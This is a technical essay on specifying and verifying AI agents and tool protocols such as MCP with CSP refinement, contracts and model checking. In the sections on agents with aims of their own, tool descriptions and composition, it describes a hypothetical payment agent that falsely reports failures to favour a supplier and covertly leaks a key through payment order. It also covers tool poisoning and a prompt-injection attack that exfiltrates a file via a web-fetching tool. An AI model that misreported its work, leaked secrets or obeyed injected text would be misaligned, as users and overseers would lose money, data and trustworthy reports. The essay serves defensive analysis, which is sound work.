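| Any secret input can occur with any visible events (generalised noninterference) | No |
| The mean response time over all runs is below one second | No |
| An approved payment can go through | No |

SHIRKER violates the requirement in the bottom row. A builder produces SHIRKER by removing from SPEC the traces that contain *pay*, and produces LEAK in the same way, by removing traces that the customer was counting on.

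Failures refinement protects some possibilities. SPEC cannot refuse *deny* after it has asked, so every agent that refines SPEC in the failures model must have a trace that includes a denial. An author can therefore protect an alternative by making the choice external, as long as someone outside the system can choose.

Clarkson and Schneider also extend safety to hyperproperties, where exposing a violation may take several runs instead of one. Refinement preserves all safety hyperproperties. In one of their examples, a system stores a secret in several shares that are useless separately, and must never output all of them across its runs. A monitor that starts afresh with each run would miss a violation if each run output only one share. When two runs are enough to reveal a violation, a checker can run two copies of the system side by side and search for a pair of runs that together violate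 the property.

### The specification of seL4

These issues came up in practice with seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls how all other programs use memory and communicate. An earlier team had spent about 25 person-years proving that its C code refines an abstract specification. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues set out to prove that secrets can't pass between programs in separate partitions of the system unless a stated policy allows it. Their proof covers all 8,830 lines of C.

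They proved secrecy for the abstract specification and used the existing refinement proof to transfer the result to the code. They estimate that this took about a tenth of the effort of working on the code directly. The transfer works only if refinement preserves the definition of secrecy, so they chose a definition that forbids nondeterminism visible to user programs. Otherwise, an implementation could resolve a visible choice based on a secret.

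The abstract specification contained such choices. In a number of places, what users could see depended on details in the kernel's memory that the specification left out. The specification represented these cases as open choices, and each one showed up as a possible leak when the team attempted the proof. The team wrote the missing details into the specification until no visible choices remained, and then had to repair the refinement proof. They left in the choices that users could never observe. Making the specification more deterministic took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, almost as much as the 26 spent on the secrecy proofs.

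The team changed the C code only by adding a new scheduler and making one minor modification to simplify the proof. Murray and colleagues point out that, apart from these changes, the kernel was no more secure than before. The team spent most of those 23 months ruling out leaky kernels that the old specification allowed but nobody had built.

The team found real channels while working on the proof. For example, seL4 destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability (a token that grants access) for it. The effect of deleting a capability therefore depends on whether a program in another partition still holds one for the same object. The team dealt with this by requiring a configuration in which a spare copy always exists. The proof does not cover timing because the formal model represents time only coarsely, so programs might still signal to each other through shared caches.

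### An agent with aims of its own

An agent with aims of its own can use any choice the specification leaves open to pursue them. Suppose a payment agent favours one supplier, paying its invoices and reporting *failed* for those of competitors. The agent still refines SPEC, even in a version whose events carry amounts and payees, and a monitor enforcing SPEC lets every event through. Each failure on its own looks like a broken service, and only comparing many payments would reveal the pattern.

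The same agent could pass on secrets. Lowe reports Roscoe's distinction between a spy, who watches a system without help from inside, and a mole, who passes information out on purpose. An agent that has read a confidential file and may pay two bills in either order can act as a mole by using the order of each pair to send one bit. With 20 pairs a day, it could leak a 128-bit encryption key within a week.

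Morgan's relation doesn't automatically prevent this. In Morgan's examples, a demon that chooses whether to set v to 0 or 1 cannot see the hidden variable, so its choice reveals nothing about that variable. This assumption is reasonable for a scheduler but not for a language model with the secret in its context. The modeller has to describe the agent's choice as one that may depend on the secret, and the relation will then reject it.

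One can reply that the agent has only used a permission, and that anyone who dislikes the result should write a tighter specification. This is correct under the definition of refinement. The rules SPEC imposes also hold whatever the agent's goals, because they hold even when the demon makes the choices. SPEC3 and the work on seL4 show that tightening can succeed, though it takes the author some work.

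But tightening the specification affects only the events in its alphabet. *Done* is a single event in SPEC, but the agent can word the real report in thousands of ways, and the wording can carry a message too. It also wouldn't make sense to fix everything, since people use a language model to write to a supplier because they don't want to settle every sentence in advance.

When a specification has to leave a choice open, its author can still decide who makes it. The scheduler that Murray and colleagues added to seL4 switches between partitions on a fixed timetable, so no partition can influence which one runs next. Similarly, a payment system could pay bills in order of due date instead of letting the agent choose the order.

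## What does a real tool protocol look like as a specification?

The payment specification fits on one line, while MCP's specification is a long English document that states its rules with the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. In CSP terms, a MUST limits what a conforming program can do or refuse, and a MAY gives the program an internal choice. A program with a reason to ignore a SHOULD still conforms, so a model of the protocol has to treat SHOULD as an internal choice too.

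The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next revision.

### The messages of a tool call

Besides the client and the server, MCP has a host, an application such as a chat program that contains the language model and runs the client. To call a tool, the client sends a request with an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. The server's response repeats the identifier so that the client can match it to the request. Over a network, the client sends each request separately, and the server either returns a single response or opens a stream, which can carry progress reports before the response.

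Until July 2026, a client had to open a session with a handshake, in which the two sides exchanged protocol versions and capabilities. During a call, the server could also send its own requests to the client, the kind of callback that caused the deadlock described earlier. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced the end of handshakes, sessions and callbacks. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

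The old design needed extra infrastructure to run at scale. *SEP-2322* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), the proposal that replaced the callbacks, describes a service that runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which sends each message to any available copy. If copy A asked the user a question, the answer could arrive at copy B, which had no record of the call. To get the answer back to A, the operator needed a shared database or a load balancer that tracked which client belonged to which copy. Meanwhile, A had to stay in memory until the user replied, which might take days or never happen.

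An "input required" result avoids this because it ends the call, and the client then repeats the call with the answers included. In an example from Roth and colleagues, an agent marks a software bug as resolved. The server asks how it was resolved, and the user selects "duplicate". After the client repeats the call with that answer, the server asks which bug it duplicates, and the third call succeeds. The server can put the information it has gathered so far in a string called the request state, which the client sends back unchanged, so any copy of the server can handle any of the three calls.

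### A client and a server in CSP

Suppose the tool makes payments and the client has a single payment to make:

`CLIENT(n) = call.n → (result.n → SKIP □ input.n → CLIENT(n+1))`

`SERVER = call?n → ((input.n → SERVER) ⊓ (pay → result.n → SERVER))`

The client starts as CLIENT(1). The notation `call?n` means that the server accepts a call with any identifier and uses n for that identifier from then on. The server's choice is internal because the server decides whether it needs more information. The client's choice is external because the client must be ready for either reply. If the server asks one question, the trace is

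`⟨call.1, input.1, call.2, pay, result.2⟩`

After *input*, SERVER is back in its initial state, so a user who never answers no longer blocks it. The client still has to be ready for *input*, or the two would deadlock. MCP partly prevents this by forbidding servers to send any kind of question that the client has not declared it can handle.

The user wants the agent to pay no more than once, which is easy to specify:

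`ONCE = pay → STOP`

We check this by running CLIENT(1) and SERVER in parallel and hiding every event except *pay*. The system passes the trace check because the server sends a result after every payment and the client stops making calls once it has a result.

### One request, two payments

Connections sometimes fail, and these two processes have no event for that. Let *break.n* be the loss of the stream that should have carried the response to call n. Leaving out breaks at other moments, the processes become:

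`CLIENT(n) = call.n → (result.n → SKIP □ input.n → CLIENT(n+1) □ break.n → CLIENT(n+1))`

`SERVER = call?n → ((input.n → SERVER) ⊓ (pay → (result.n → SERVER □ break.n → SERVER)))`

Both additions follow the July revision. According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes, a broken stream loses the request, and the client must reissue it as a new request with a new identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation and to send no further messages about that request. The server should also stop working on the request as soon as practical, but it may already have made the payment by then.

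The system now has the trace

`⟨call.1, pay, break.1, call.2, pay⟩`

Hiding *break.1* leaves ⟨call.1, pay, call.2, pay⟩. ONCE forbids this, and so does SPEC, which allows only *done* after a payment. Yet both programs have followed the protocol. The client repeated a lost request, as it must, and the server received a valid request and carried it out. The server could not report the first payment, because the rules forbid further messages about a cancelled request. It also could not recognise the second call as a repeat by its identifier, because the rules require a new one.

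One could read the client's rule more narrowly, as requiring a new identifier only if the client retries, but the trace conforms under either reading. Never retrying isn't a solution, because the stream can also break before the server has paid. The client sees ⟨call.1, break.1⟩ whether or not the server has paid, so it can't react differently to the two cases, and it risks paying twice if it repeats the call or not paying at all if it doesn't. Checking for the payment before retrying doesn't fully solve this, because the server may still be processing the first call and may pay just after the check.

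Akuma (2026), in *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS*, warns of the same gap. A server can conform to MCP and still leave its caller unable to tell whether a change went through before the network failed. Akuma also notes that work may continue after a client disconnects.

Asking the user to confirm the payment does not close the gap either:

`⟨call.1, input.1, call.2, pay, break.2, call.3, pay⟩`

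The server asks for confirmation with *input.1*, and the second call carries the user's yes. When that call's stream breaks, the client sends the same yes again in the third call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers include an expiry time, the user's identity and a description of the request in the request state. These measures limit who can reuse an answer, for what and for how long, but a server that needs to accept each answer only once has to enforce that separately.

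### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, while turning it up by one degree is not. Payments are not naturally idempotent, but an idempotency key can make them so. Munjal, a speaker at a developers' conference on MCP, gives three rules. The caller chooses the key before the first attempt and reuses it on every retry. If the server has already saved the key, it returns the stored result without repeating the work. The server saves the key and the effect of the call in one transaction.

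In CSP, the server remembers the set K of keys for which it has already paid. Leaving out *input*, it is:

```
SERVER(K) = call?n?k → if k ∈ K then REPLY(n, K)
                       else pay → REPLY(n, K ∪ {k})

REPLY(n, K) = result.n → SERVER(K) □ break.n → SERVER(K)
```

With this server, a broken stream leads to the trace

`⟨call.1.k, pay, break.1, call.2.k, result.2⟩`

which contains only one payment. The client can now safely repeat the call until it gets a result. A user who really wants to make two identical payments can still do so, because the second payment gets a new key.

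The formula adds k to K in the same step that follows *pay*, which is Munjal's third rule. If a real server pays and then crashes before saving the key, the retry pays again. Akuma's example server avoids this by writing the change and the stored response to its database in a single transaction. If two calls with the same key arrive at once, only one transaction succeeds, and the other call gets the stored response. A caller that reuses a key with different arguments gets an error. But that server only hands out data from its own database. A payment usually happens at a bank, outside any transaction the server controls, so the server would have to pass the key to the bank, and the bank would have to honour it.

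The protection also lasts only as long as the server stores the key. In Akuma's configuration, records expire after 15 minutes, which is reasonable for reading through a dataset, but a payment agent that retried after an hour would pay twice.

MCP has no field for such a key. In March 2026, the developer MarlzRana proposed in *wip* (2026) to add one to the Python library. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because libraries can't introduce fields that the specification lacks. The July list of changes doesn't include the field either. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, notes that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it.

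A tool's author can still make the key an ordinary argument, as Akuma does, but a language model normally fills in a tool's arguments. If the client software repeats a lost call by itself, it reuses the old key, but if the model retries after an error message, it may well generate a new key, and the server will then treat the retry as a new payment. It is therefore safer for the client software to choose the key.

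### What tool annotations promise

MCP lets a server describe how its tools behave. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no annotations: whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether it is idempotent, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a server leaves them out, the client should assume the worst, so a tool counts as unsafe to repeat by default.

For a payment tool without an idempotency key, "not idempotent" is the accurate value. It signals that a retry may pay twice, but it gives the client no safe way to recover a lost call. If the key is one of the arguments, a second call with the same arguments has no further effect, so the tool can accurately be marked idempotent. A client that trusts the server can then repeat lost calls automatically.

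However, the annotations are only hints, and clients must not trust them unless they trust the server. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When developers first discussed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The post recommends using hints for decisions such as when to show a confirmation dialog, and relying on the authorisation layer or the software that runs the tool for guarantees.

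An annotation is thus a claim about the server's process that somebody still has to check. "Idempotent" amounts to the claim that the server refines a process like SERVER(K), at least for payments, and a client that relies on the annotation is trusting that this refinement holds.

### Does the new revision refine the old one?

A developer who upgrades a server may want to know whether it still does everything correctly by the old standard. Here is a call in which the server asks one question, first under the previous revision and then under the new one:

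`⟨initialize, initialized, call, elicit, answer, result⟩`

`⟨call.1, input.1, call.2, result.2⟩`

Compared directly, neither revision refines the other. A new client can begin with a call, which the old rules forbid before the handshake, and an old client begins with a handshake, which no longer exists. But these differences only concern how the exchange is set up. In both cases an agent called a tool, the server asked a question, the user answered it and the tool returned a result.

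To compare the two fairly, one has to translate one alphabet into the other. CSP can do this by renaming some events and hiding others:

| Old revision | New revision |
|---|---|
| *initialize*, *initialized* (hidden) | no counterpart |
| *call* | a call with no answers attached |
| *elicit* | an "input required" result with a question |
| *answer* | a repeated call with the answers attached |
| *result* | a final result |

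After this translation, both traces become ⟨call, elicit, answer, result⟩. Of the differences that matter, one favours the new revision. Older versions recommended that servers question the user only while handling a request from the client, and the new one requires this, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate. The new revision therefore removes the trace ⟨elicit⟩, in which a server questions the user without a request from the client, and a refinement is allowed to remove traces.

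Lost responses are less clear-cut. Under the old revision, a client could reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed, if the server supported this. The new revision removed the feature. Because the feature was optional, the old rules already permitted ⟨call, pay, call, pay⟩, so the new rules allow no new behavior here. But an old server that redelivered lost results, together with a client that collected them, could avoid the second payment. If the specification is that old system, the upgraded one does not refine it, because it allows a second payment that the user might see on a bank statement.

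Gerard and Singh's *Formalizing and Verifying Protocol Refinements* (2013) presents Proton, a tool that checks whether one business protocol refines another under a mapping between them that the user supplies. For example, paying by cheque is a way of paying, although it involves different messages and participants from a general payment protocol.

The mapping needs as much scrutiny as the two processes. Suppose somebody compares HASTY with SPEC and hides *ask* and *approve* on the grounds that they are internal to the company:

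`SPEC \ {ask, approve} ⊑ HASTY`

This holds in all three models. With the approval hidden, SPEC can go straight from *request* to *pay*, which is all that HASTY does. The proof would be correct, but hiding the approval would have removed the rule against unapproved payments from the specification before the check began.

### Schlapbach's formal semantics

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) attempts to describe MCP mathematically using the π-calculus, a relative of CSP in which processes can also send each other channels to communicate on. It compares MCP with schema-guided dialogue, a research framework in which a dialogue model learns to use an unfamiliar service by reading a description of it. Each service offers "intents", such as booking a flight, and each intent has slots to fill in, such as the origin and the date.

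Schlapbach translates each intent into an MCP tool and claims that the two are strongly bisimilar. Two processes are strongly bisimilar if we can pair their states so that the initial states form a pair and, whenever either state in a pair can take a step, the other can take a single step with the same label so that the resulting states also form a pair. Schlapbach treats certain labels as the same, such as *invoke* in the dialogue framework and *call* in MCP.

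Bisimulation looks more closely than traces do. Consider

`P = ask → (approve → STOP □ deny → STOP)`

`Q = (ask → approve → STOP) □ (ask → deny → STOP)`

P and Q have the same traces. After *ask*, P can accept either answer. Q's two branches begin with the same event, so the approver can't choose between them, and Q may reach a state that accepts only *approve*. P has no matching state after *ask*, so P and Q are not bisimilar.

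The claimed bisimulation fails on the first call. With the paper's names for the states, the two sides are:

```
Dialogue:  Intent —invoke→ Execute —execute→ Result
MCP:       Tool —call→ Validate —τ→ Execute —execute→ Result
```

MCP has an extra internal step, τ, in which the server checks the arguments. After one side performs *invoke* and MCP performs *call*, they are in the states Execute and Validate. Strong bisimulation would require these states to be partners, but Execute can perform *execute*, while Validate can only take the internal step. Schlapbach's proof matches the single step *invoke* with the two steps *call* and τ, which strong bisimulation doesn't allow.

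Weak bisimulation does allow this, because any number of internal steps, including none, can accompany a visible one. But the two sides still differ on some inputs. The dialogue rule checks only that every required slot has a value, while the MCP rule checks the arguments against a schema, which in Schlapbach's translation includes the permitted types and values. If the permitted origins are Zurich, New York and London, a request to fly from Atlantis goes ahead on the dialogue side and produces an error on the MCP side.

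The translation also has gaps. It turns the dialogue framework's Execute state into a ToolCall state, for which the paper gives no rule, so the translated process would stop there. It also doesn't cover the step where a dialogue collects a slot's value. None of this looks hard to repair. One could add the missing checks and rules and prove weak bisimulation instead. The basic idea that an intent and a tool with the same description behave alike would probably survive. Schlapbach lists redoing the proofs in a proof assistant as future work, and a proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step.

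### An approval that the equivalence cannot see

How the paper handles approval is a deeper problem. Each intent has a flag that marks whether it is a transaction, such as a booking, that needs the user's approval. The paper's rules make approval a condition for performing *execute*, but neither side has an event for giving or refusing it. The translation into MCP drops the flag.

Two intents that differ only in whether they require approval translate into the same MCP tool. If each is equivalent to its translation, they are equivalent to each other, so the equivalence can't distinguish a service that asks before booking from one that doesn't. One could object that an intent without approval can't perform *execute*. In that case the two intents behave differently, and the theorem is false for at least one of them.

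Schlapbach recognises that the translation loses the flag, and lists approval and a machine-readable flag for transactions among the things MCP lacks. The claim about transactions is too strong, because MCP's annotations on read-only and destructive tools date from March 2025, a year before the paper appeared, though clients could not rely on them.

The proposed remedy, called MCP+, adds information to each tool. A tool states whether it reads, writes or deletes, whether it needs approval, which errors to expect and how to recover from them, and which other tools must run first. It also has a short summary, so that an agent can choose among many tools without reading every full description. For tools that write or delete, Schlapbach makes the approval an event. In CSP notation:

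`WRITE = call → (approve → execute → ok → STOP □ deny → cancelled → STOP)`

This is the most useful part of the paper, because WRITE is a specification in the sense used here. In every trace of WRITE, *approve* comes before *execute*, and the same is true of every process that refines WRITE. Schlapbach's theorem that approval precedes execution holds for tools that behave like WRITE. It doesn't apply to a server that declares "requires approval" and then pays without asking, since declaring a behavior doesn't guarantee it.

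The event also undermines the paper's main claim about MCP+, that it is fully equivalent to schema-guided dialogue. WRITE performs a visible *approve*, and the dialogue side has no matching event, so restoring the equivalence would require adding one there. The claim that one can translate back and forth without loss also fails, because a tool marked "delete" becomes a transaction in the dialogue framework, and every transaction comes back as a tool marked "write". A user deciding whether to approve would want to know which it was.

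### Instructions in a tool's description

Schlapbach also claims to rule out tool poisoning, an attack in which a tool's description contains instructions for the language model, for example to send passwords to the attacker. The theorem assumes that descriptions are inert data. Under the paper's typing rules, an agent can display text but can't execute it, so a malicious description can do no harm.

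This argument is sensible for an ordinary program but not for a language model, which reads the description to decide which tools to call. The text can influence that decision without anyone executing it as code, so an attacker needs only tool calls that the protocol allows. The NSA guide describes a demonstration in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led a client to expose a user's WhatsApp messages, which came from a different, trusted server. The malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to the harmful one later.

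In CSP terms, the typing rule limits which events the agent can perform on a description, but not how the agent resolves its internal choices after reading one. Schlapbach proposes using information-flow methods to study descriptions that an attacker partly controls. These methods suit the problem, although the theorem already fails when the server itself is the attacker.

### Equivalence and refinement

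Even a correct proof of equivalence would establish something different from refinement. Equivalence is symmetric, which suits a developer who wants to replace one protocol with another without anyone noticing. As a test of whether an agent follows its rules, it is too strict, since it would reject AGENT for never reporting a failure. It is also too lenient, because two protocols that both let an agent pay without approval can be equivalent.

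Weakly bisimilar processes have the same traces, so if one refines a specification in the traces model, the other does too. A developer who proves that a protocol never allows an unapproved payment could therefore apply the result to any weakly bisimilar protocol, provided that approvals and payments are visible events in both.

Freedom from livelock does not carry over in this way. The polling client described earlier shows this if its polls are hidden and the server can reply either *working* or *completed* each time. Weak bisimulation pairs every state in the polling loop with the single state of a client that is about to deliver its result, because a result can still be reached from each of them through internal steps. But only the first client can poll forever. If a developer relied on such a proof to replace a direct call with a polled task, users could wait indefinitely for an answer,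 and only a check in the failures-divergences model would reveal the problem.

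## Do the guarantees survive when agents and tools are combined?

A payment system consists of an agent, its tools and the software between them, and each part may come from a different company. Checking them all together is expensive because their states multiply, and every update to one part would call for a new check. CSP has a law that avoids much of this work. Write C[P] for any system, built with CSP's operators, that contains the process P. Then

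`P ⊑ Q  implies  C[P] ⊑ C[Q]`

If Q refines P, a system that contains Q refines the same system with P in its place. FS(E)L's *Using refinement*, a page from an older FDR manual, concludes that an engineer can replace any component with one that refines it and keep every correctness property proved with the same notion of refinement.

Parallel composition preserves refinement in the traces model. If we keep only the events in Q's alphabet from any trace of R ∥ Q, we get a trace of Q. Since Q refines P, this is also a trace of P, so R ∥ P can perform the original trace too.

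Take SERVICE, the payment service described earlier, which chooses internally whether to answer each *send* with *paid* or *error*. Combine it with an agent that behaves exactly like SPEC3, and so reports a failure only after an error, and hide *send* and *error*:

`SYSTEM = (SPEC3 ∥ SERVICE) \ {send, error}`

If we read *paid* as *pay*, SYSTEM behaves exactly like SPEC. Now suppose the operator switches to a provider whose service never fails:

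`RELIABLE = send → paid → RELIABLE`

RELIABLE refines SERVICE because it only settles SERVICE's internal choice. By the law, the new system refines SPEC, and nobody has to check the agent again. Working out the new system by hand gives AGENT, which confirms the result.

The law also applies to a service that is always down. `DOWN = send → error → DOWN` refines SERVICE, and using it turns the system into SHIRKER, which refines SPEC but never pays.

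The law requires the same notion of refinement for the component and the whole system. A service that accepts *send* and then freezes refines SERVICE in the traces model. The law then guarantees that the system still never pays without approval, but the system deadlocks and the user no longer gets an answer. To keep the guarantee of an answer, the engineer has to check the new service in the failures model.

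### Why test scores do not combine

Testing has no comparable law, because combining a component with a new agent or tool may create situations that the tests didn't include. A refinement check, by contrast, covers everything the component's surroundings could do to it.

Developers sometimes estimate the reliability of a combination by multiplying the scores of its parts, which is correct only if the parts fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the model mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. If two such agents each failed on 10% of tasks, independent failures would coincide on 1% of tasks. With the measured overlap, they would coincide on about 9.5%, so a second copy meant to catch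 the first one's mistakes would miss nearly all of them. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

Dropping the assumption of independence leaves only a weak guarantee. If four stages each succeed on 75% of tasks, the guaranteed success rate of the whole pipeline is zero, because each stage might fail on a different quarter of the tasks. To get a useful figure, Bhardwaj and colleagues had to run the combined pipeline and measure how the stages behave together.

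Refinement guarantees can be combined even if the agents are not statistically independent, because refinement concerns which behaviours are possible, regardless of how often they occur. Two copies of a model may have all the same blind spots, but if each copy refines its specification, the pair refines the combined specification.

### Properties that no component promised

The law preserves what the combined specifications already guarantee. It can't supply a property that they lack. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, recount an attack that the security group Snyk Labs had described. An agent uses two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that can read local files. It fetches a page containing a hidden instruction, reads a private file as the page tells it to, and uses the web server again to send the contents to the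 attacker. Both servers do exactly what their makers promised:

`WEB = fetch → WEB`

`FILES = read → FILES`

The combination has the trace ⟨fetch, read, fetch⟩, where the second *fetch* can send out the file's contents in a web address. Replacing either server with a more predictable one wouldn't help, since both are already completely predictable.

A developer who wants to rule this out has to add a component that promises it:

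`GUARD = fetch → GUARD □ read → SEALED`

`SEALED = read → SEALED`

GUARD takes part in every *fetch* and every *read*, and blocks every *fetch* after the first *read*. A component in parallel can block shared events but can't add any, so WEB ∥ FILES ∥ GUARD never fetches after reading, whatever agent is connected to it. This guarantee requires that the agent have no other way to reach the web. The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as checking a claim in a local document against a web page.

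*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) develops the same idea much further. With each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call satisfies a contract, and a checker runs the call only if the proof is correct. The guarantees still depend on assumptions, but they hold for every agent because none of the assumptions are about the agent.

### Five agent protocols, alone and in combination

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) looked systematically for missing promises in MCP and four other protocols, including A2A, which agents use to delegate tasks to one another. They extracted every clause that affects behaviour from each protocol's documents, and recorded whom the clause binds and whether it uses MUST, SHOULD or MAY. For MCP, they extracted 37 clauses from eight documents. They turned these records into TLA+ models and checked them against eleven security principles, for example that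 sensitive operations need explicit consent and that an agent can't pass on more authority than it holds. The model checker searches the states of a small instance and, like FDR, returns a trace when it finds a violation.

Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols against eleven principles and found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations. They also ran 42 tests against real software. Some of the principles come from the protocols and others from the researchers, so not every violation breaches a protocol. MCP required servers to sanitise what their tools return, so its reference software breached the standard by not doing so. A2A set no limit on passing on authority, so a violation there exposes a gap in the design.

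Each model separates three kinds of action. Protocol actions are steps the specification allows, environment actions are mishaps such as an expired token, and adversary actions are things an attacker can do. A counterexample therefore shows whether the problem requires an attacker. In CSP, a modeller can get the same separation by writing the attacker as its own process, as Lowe did with the intruder.

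Zheng and Zhang then joined protocols through a bridge, a program that passes content from one to the other. Of 21 properties they required of these combinations, 20 failed. A follow-up by a larger team, whose system is called AgentThread, extended the work three months later:

| | Zheng and Zhang, March 2026 | Zheng and colleagues, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in single protocols | 33 | 35 |
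| Tests on real software | 42 | 80 |
| Combined models | 5 | 8 |
| Failed properties of combinations | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

AgentThread builds a combined model from the steps of both protocols and adds the bridge's own steps. Each bridge step needs a permission from a list of what the bridge may read, write or pass on, so a counterexample also shows which permission made it possible. AgentThread replays the counterexample on real software where that software can carry it out. In a typical counterexample, an MCP tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions, the bridge forwards the text to a group of A2A agents, and one of them ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol keeps a complete record of the escalation, because the bridge lies outside both.

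The 30 failures out of 43 don't measure how often real systems fail, since the researchers chose which properties to check. The models contain only a few agents and stop after 12 operations, so they are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Only nine of the 80 tests concerned combinations, and four of those inspected source code or types without running an attack. The study also used the previous revision of MCP. In one of its counterexamples, a credential stays valid after a session closes, even with no attacker involved, but the current revision no longer has sessions.

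These results don't contradict the law. The law relates a system to the same system with a component replaced. The combined models add a bridge, and the researchers then check for properties that neither protocol guaranteed. In the A2A example, the limit on authority was already missing when they checked A2A by itself.

Consent is a more subtle case. Suppose one protocol requires consent for a sensitive operation, and a bridge can route the same operation through another protocol that doesn't. The first protocol's guarantee still holds in the combination, because it covers only operations that run through that protocol. But the user wanted the operation never to run without consent, whatever the route, and neither protocol guarantees that.

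Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was responsible for each control. No protocol was responsible for what happens across a bridge. In 18 of the 32 gaps they found, a specification assigned the duty to somebody, but the software provided no way to carry it out.

One remedy, described in *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (Stutz and D'Osualdo, 2025), is to specify the behaviour of the whole system first, then derive a specification for each participant and check each participant against its own. Some overall behaviours can't be divided up this way. Suppose an arbiter picks one of two candidates as leader and tells only the winner. A rule can require the winner to then inform the loser, but not the loser to inform the winner, because the loser has no way of knowing that it lost. The rule about web pages and files has the same problem,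 because the web server can't refuse to fetch after a *read* that it isn't notified of. GUARD solves this by taking part in both events.

### Inputs and outputs

An agent controls its outputs, such as whether it pays, but not its inputs, such as whether the approver says yes. In SPEC, *request*, *approve* and *deny* are inputs, and the other five events are outputs. CSP does not distinguish inputs from outputs, which sometimes makes refinement too strict. Suppose a new version of AGENT also accepts *cancel* after a request. If *cancel* is in the alphabet, the new version fails the check because it has the trace ⟨request, cancel⟩, which SPEC forbids. Yet users who never cancel would notice no difference.

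*Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) defines a relation that treats inputs and outputs in opposite ways. The implementation may produce only outputs that the specification permits, and it may refuse only inputs that the specification may refuse. If a system has no inputs, the relation is ordinary trace refinement.

The version of AGENT with *cancel* passes this test, but so would an agent that responds to *cancel* by paying without approval. If an implementation accepts an input that the specification may refuse, the test allows any behaviour afterwards. An author who wants the approval rule to hold after a cancellation has to include *cancel* in the specification.

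The computer scientists Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger used interface automata to build a theory of components on this distinction. Omitting an input from an interface automaton means assuming that its environment won't send that input. When two automata run together, a state is illegal if one can send a shared event that the other isn't ready to receive. The MCP client that accepted only a result and the server that sent a question reach such a state right after *call*. In CSP the server waits and the pair deadlocks, but in interface automata the mismatch is an error, because a receiver can't stop a sender from sending.

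*The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) formally defines a proper environment for a component as one that never leads it into an illegal state, and two components as compatible if at least one environment can keep the pair out of illegal states. For example, if the server asks questions only about large payments, a user who makes only small ones avoids the problem. The pair is therefore compatible, and the combined interface includes the assumption that nobody requests a large payment.

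*Interface Simulation Distances* (2012) describes refinement as a game for a version of interface automata theory. Player 1 picks either an input that the specification accepts or an output that the implementation can produce. Player 2 must match it with the same event on the other side. The implementation refines the specification if Player 2 can keep matching these choices forever. DEAF fails because Player 2 can't match the input *deny* from SPEC, and HASTY fails because Player 2 can't match the output *pay* from HASTY. Player 1 can never pick the extra *cancel*, because Player 1 takes inputs only from the specification.

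*Alternating refinement relations* (1998), by Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi, introduced refinement as a game. The game tests whether some components refine their specifications without constraining the others. This is the right test for an agent with a human approver, because the agent could otherwise avoid ever making a wrong payment by preventing anyone from giving it instructions. A program can check the step-by-step version of the relation in polynomial time, which is much faster in the worst case than comparing traces.

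An agent that accepts a request and then falls silent wins this game, because Player 1 never finds an output to challenge. Janssen and colleagues deal with this as testers do, by treating silence as an output. SPEC has to ask for approval after *request*, so it can't be silent there, and the silent agent fails, as it does in CSP's failures model.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Instead of leaving an input out, a designer can write the assumption down. Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Flow Interfaces*, define assumptions as constraints on the environments in which a component can safely be used, and guarantees as promises that the designer asks of the team that builds it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply such contracts to language-model agents. If A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumption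 and G the set that meet the guarantee, an agent M satisfies the contract when

`behaviours(M) ⊆ G ∪ ¬A`

where ¬A contains all the behaviours outside A. This is refinement again, with a specification that permits anything if the assumption fails. One component can safely replace another if its contract assumes no more and guarantees no less.

The payment server with idempotency keys has a contract of this kind. It guarantees at most one payment per purchase, assuming the client reuses the key when it repeats a call. An engineer who connects a client to the server has to check that the client guarantees this reuse. Otherwise the user may pay twice even though the server has satisfied its contract.

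Circular guarantees don't ensure good behaviour. Suppose two agents each guarantee to behave well if the other does. By the formula, a run in which both misbehave satisfies both contracts, because each contract's assumption is false.

For a language model, someone also has to enforce the guarantee. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that call a model and act on its reply, points out that a condition on the reply holds only where the program checks it. In the systems it examined, 48% of model outputs determined what the program did next or ran as commands.

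### When hostile text breaks the assumption

Attackers can write part of an agent's input. Suppose an agent's contract guarantees that it will pay only the invoices its user asked it to pay, and assumes that tool results contain no instructions. If a tool returns a web page with an attacker's instruction to pay another invoice, the assumption is false, so by the formula the agent satisfies its contract even if it pays the attacker.

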